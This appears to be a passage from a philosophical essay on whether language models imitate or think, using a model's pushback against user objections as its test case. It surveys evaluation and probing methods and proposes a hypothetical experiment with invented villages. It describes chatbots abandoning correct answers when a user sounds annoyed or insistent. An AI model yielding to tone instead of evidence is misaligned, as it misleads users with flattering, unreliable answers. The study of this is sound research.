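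Shortcuts fail somewhere, and a determined questioner can look for where. Rapaport takes from Dennett a distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. He thinks that whether we treat a model as intelligent matters more than what intelligence is, and he may be right when the question is how society should handle chatbots. But even someone who takes the intentional stance needs aggressive probing. Suppose we predict that a chatbot will keep an answer because it believes it. If it drops the answer as soon as the user sounds annoyed, the belief was a bad basis for prediction. In practice, Dennett's view and Block's both lead to harder tests.

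### Learned by copying, produced by thinking

A third view is that the two accounts answer different questions. "Imitation" describes how a model acquired a behaviour and "cognition" describes how the model produces it now, so both can be true. A child learns to count by repeating what adults say, and later uses the same words to find out how many plates to put on the table.

Block's paper supports this view, although people usually cite it against machine intelligence. He says that if engineers build a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems, its intelligence will be its own, just as ours is our own even if it came mainly from our parents' efforts. Blockhead's problem is that it only passes on other people's answers. Millière and Buckner point out that many empiricist philosophers have gone further, holding that flexible enough copying of abstract patterns could be the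 *basis* of intelligence.

The view makes things a little too easy, because "imitation" has another sense. When we say an actor is imitating a drunk, we mean partly that he is sober, not just that he learned the behaviour from drunks. The imitation account uses the word in this second sense, since the model is supposed to lack the capacity that produces the behaviour in people. It therefore does conflict with the cognition account. An actor and a real drunk may have learned the same behaviour from the same person, so where a model got its behaviour can't settle which account is right.

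A model may also have the capacity but exercise it in a way no person does. Block imagines Martians whose inner workings are very different from ours, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms. Such a model would satisfy the cognition account, which requires only that its processes perform the same functions. But we couldn't use it to find out how people think, and we should expect it to fail in cases where people don't.

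For a behaviour such as pushback, we need to find out whether anything in the model serves the same function as the human capacity and, if so, whether it works the same way.

### What different tests can show

**Invented tasks**, which appear nowhere in a model's training text, can show that the model isn't looking up its answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give the answer to 13 × 12. A model that solves invented tasks may still be using a shortcut, so the paper calls such tests suggestive rather than diagnostic.

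It is also hard to be sure that a task is new. Developers search the training text for copies of test questions, but they can easily miss a paraphrase. Millière and Buckner mention evidence that GPT-4 did much worse on programming problems that were not in its training data than its reported scores implied. The safest tasks are ones that researchers generate just before the test, with made-up names and facts. But if the format is too strange, a failure may only mean that the model didn't understand what to do.

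**Altered versions of known tasks.** In a classic test of theory of mind, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, another person moves it, and a child has to say where the first person will look for it. In 2023 Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on such tasks. Tomer Ullman then made small changes that should have mattered to anyone following the story, such as making a container transparent, and performance dropped sharply.

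A drop like this casts doubt on the earlier success, but researchers should also give the altered versions to people, in case the changes confuse them too. Passing the altered versions rules out one explanation of a model's success but leaves others, and Ullman warned against concluding too much from a pass. The test is also less reliable for later models, which can learn from the altered stories now on the internet.

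**Removing information.** Quanta mentions Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. He failed when experimenters used questioners who didn't know the answer, because he had been watching for small movements people made when he reached the right number. The test removed the information a trick would need but left the problem unchanged.

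Researchers can also remove information the capacity would need. Someone who understands a game can't play it well without knowing the rules, so if a model does well without them, something other than understanding is producing its success. Liu and Ding used this reasoning when they deleted Centaur's instructions. The test is much more informative when the model still does well than when its performance falls. A fall shows that the model used the missing words, but it may have only reacted to a single telling phrase.

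Comparing a model's pretrained and post-trained versions can show at which stage a behaviour appeared, but not what produces it. Gemma 2 9B backed down before any post-training, but pretraining could have taught it either to weigh objections or just to write the way people do when someone objects.

Comparing an assistant with a pretrained model also has two confounds. A pretrained model hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, so researchers have to write the conversation out as a transcript, and a different result may be due to the transcript. The internet also now contains millions of chatbot replies, and a model that has only been pretrained may have learned from these how an assistant apologises.

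One test is to remove every passage in which someone gives in to an objection or stands firm against one, then train a model on the remaining text. If the model still gives in to good arguments and resists bad ones, it can't have learned this by copying such passages, and a more general ability becomes the likely explanation. Researchers would also need to compare it with a second model, trained with the same amount of text removed at random, because having less text could make any model worse.

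Like Schneider's plan to keep a model away from talk of consciousness, this depends on a thorough filter. The filter would have to catch arguments in novels, court reports and code comments, and would surely miss some. Researchers can only afford to train fairly small models this way, so a failure might reflect the model's size.

**Intervening on internal signals.** All the designs so far test a model from outside. Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from the model's internal signals. Millière and Buckner use a pond to illustrate the limits of probing. If we throw in block letters that spell a word, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent it. They say that to represent something, a signal must carry information about it, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable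 of being wrong.

To test for influence, researchers can delete the information and see what changes. Suppose that a probe reads it from the signals *h* along a direction *w*. They replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / |*w*|²) *w*,

which removes whatever lies along *w* and leaves the rest alone. If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), *h*′ is (0, 4). The probe now gives the same reading for every input. They then train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and continue until no probe of this kind finds anything. If the model gets worse at the task, it was probably using the information.

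Interventions come closest to testing the cognition account, because that account is a claim about causes. But a null result may only mean that the model stores the information in a more complicated form, or has a backup. A large enough intervention can also disrupt the model in general, so researchers should compare it with an equally large one in a random direction. Even a perfect result would show only what the signal does in the model, not that people do it in the same way.

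### An experiment on pushback

An experiment that combined several of these designs would be a better test than any one of them. Kumaran and colleagues have varied how accurate an adviser was, and *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* separated unsupported pressure from information. The following design adds invented facts and steering, and all its results are hypothetical.

The prompt asks which of two made-up villages, Tarn and Velo, has the older bridge. It gives several local registers and how often each is right. Two registers, each right 70% of the time and independent of each other, list Tarn's bridge as older. The model answers "Tarn". If both villages were equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of Tarn are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84.5%.

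The user then objects that the Harrow register gives Velo. This register is right 50%, 60% or 95% of the time, and its reliability appears only in the notes at the start. The objection is therefore worded the same whether the argument is worthless or very good, so a model that responds only to the wording can't adjust its response to the register's reliability.

Separately, the user is either polite ("I think it's Velo") or insistent ("I've already told you, it's Velo. Stop arguing."). Insistence can be evidence, because people often insist when they know something. Researchers would therefore state in the prompt that the user has seen no register except Harrow. They would also use new names for every question, let Velo be the first answer half the time, and try several wordings of each objection.

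The table shows how confident an ideal reasoner would be in Tarn after the objection. It also shows how often two imaginary models, one that weighs the evidence and one that follows the tone, switch to Velo.

| Harrow is right | Ideal confidence in Tarn | Weighs evidence: polite / insistent | Follows tone: polite / insistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 84.5% | 10% / 12% | 30% / 70% |
| 60% of the time | 78.4% | 15% / 18% | 30% / 70% |
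| 95% of the time | 22.3% | 80% / 82% | 30% / 70% |

When the register improves from 50% to 95%, the first model switches 70 points more often and the second doesn't change. When the user becomes insistent, the first model switches only about 2 points more often, while the second switches 40 points more often. If we had tested only polite users and a single register, we might not have noticed much difference between the models.

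Researchers should give people the same texts, which is easy because the texts contain everything they need. People would probably not match the ideal column. They tend to give advice too little weight, and many go along with a group even when they can see it is wrong. So some response to tone isn't evidence against a human-like process in a model, and a model that ignored tone completely might reason better but be less like us.

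Researchers next steer the model's confidence. They find a direction for confidence much as Kumaran and colleagues did for abstaining, but they compare questions on which the registers strongly support an answer with questions on which they barely do, with no user objecting in either set. They then measure how hard they must push along this direction to change the model's first answer as much as one extra 70% register would. This sets the size of the push before any user objects, so the researchers can't adjust it later to get the result they want.

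They then apply the push just before the model replies to the user. If the signal works as confidence, each push should count as another 70% register for Tarn. The ideal confidence in Tarn, against the 95% register, is 22.3% with no push, 40% with one and 61% with two. A model that normally switches should therefore keep its answer more often with each push.

But a push that made the model less willing to agree would have the same effect, and earlier steering experiments couldn't distinguish this from greater confidence. To separate the two, the researchers switch the sides, so that the user now insists that the model stick with Tarn, while a new entry in the notes, from a 95% register, gives Velo. If the push increases confidence in Tarn, the model should keep Tarn, but if it reduces willingness to agree, the model should go against the user and switch to Velo.

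The simple version of the imitation account is that the model continues an argument the way arguments usually go. It predicts that the reliability of the Harrow register will make little difference, because the objection always reads the same. It also gives no reason to expect a signal from quiet questions about registers to affect an argument by a predictable amount. The cognition account predicts that switching will depend on the registers' reliability and that the pushes will work roughly as calculated. If both of these predictions came true, the simple imitation account would be wrong about this behaviour.

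Shanahan's role-play account would still be possible, since a sensible character would also weigh the registers, and the signal might represent how sure the *character* is. Researchers could test this by asking the model to write the reply of a stubborn man who has read the same notes. If the signal still matched the evidence while the man kept insisting he was right, the model would have an estimate separate from the part it was playing. If the signal rose with his certainty, we couldn't tell whether the ordinary assistant's confidence was anything more than a character's.

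Several other results would not settle the dispute. Post-training may have made a model so firm, or so agreeable, that it gives the same response every time, whatever is going on inside it. A model might also weigh the registers correctly but not respond to the push. Supporters of the cognition account could then say that the researchers had found the wrong direction, while opponents could say that there was none to find. A model that follows only the tone isn't using confidence when it pushes back, but it may still use confidence to decide whether to answer.

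Many newer models might write out Bayes' rule before they reply, which would make the experiment both easier and harder. Researchers could change a number in the written calculation and see whether the answer changed with it. If it did, the model would be able to weigh an objection, at least for problems it can express in numbers. But it would be using a method that hardly anyone uses when arguing about a bridge.
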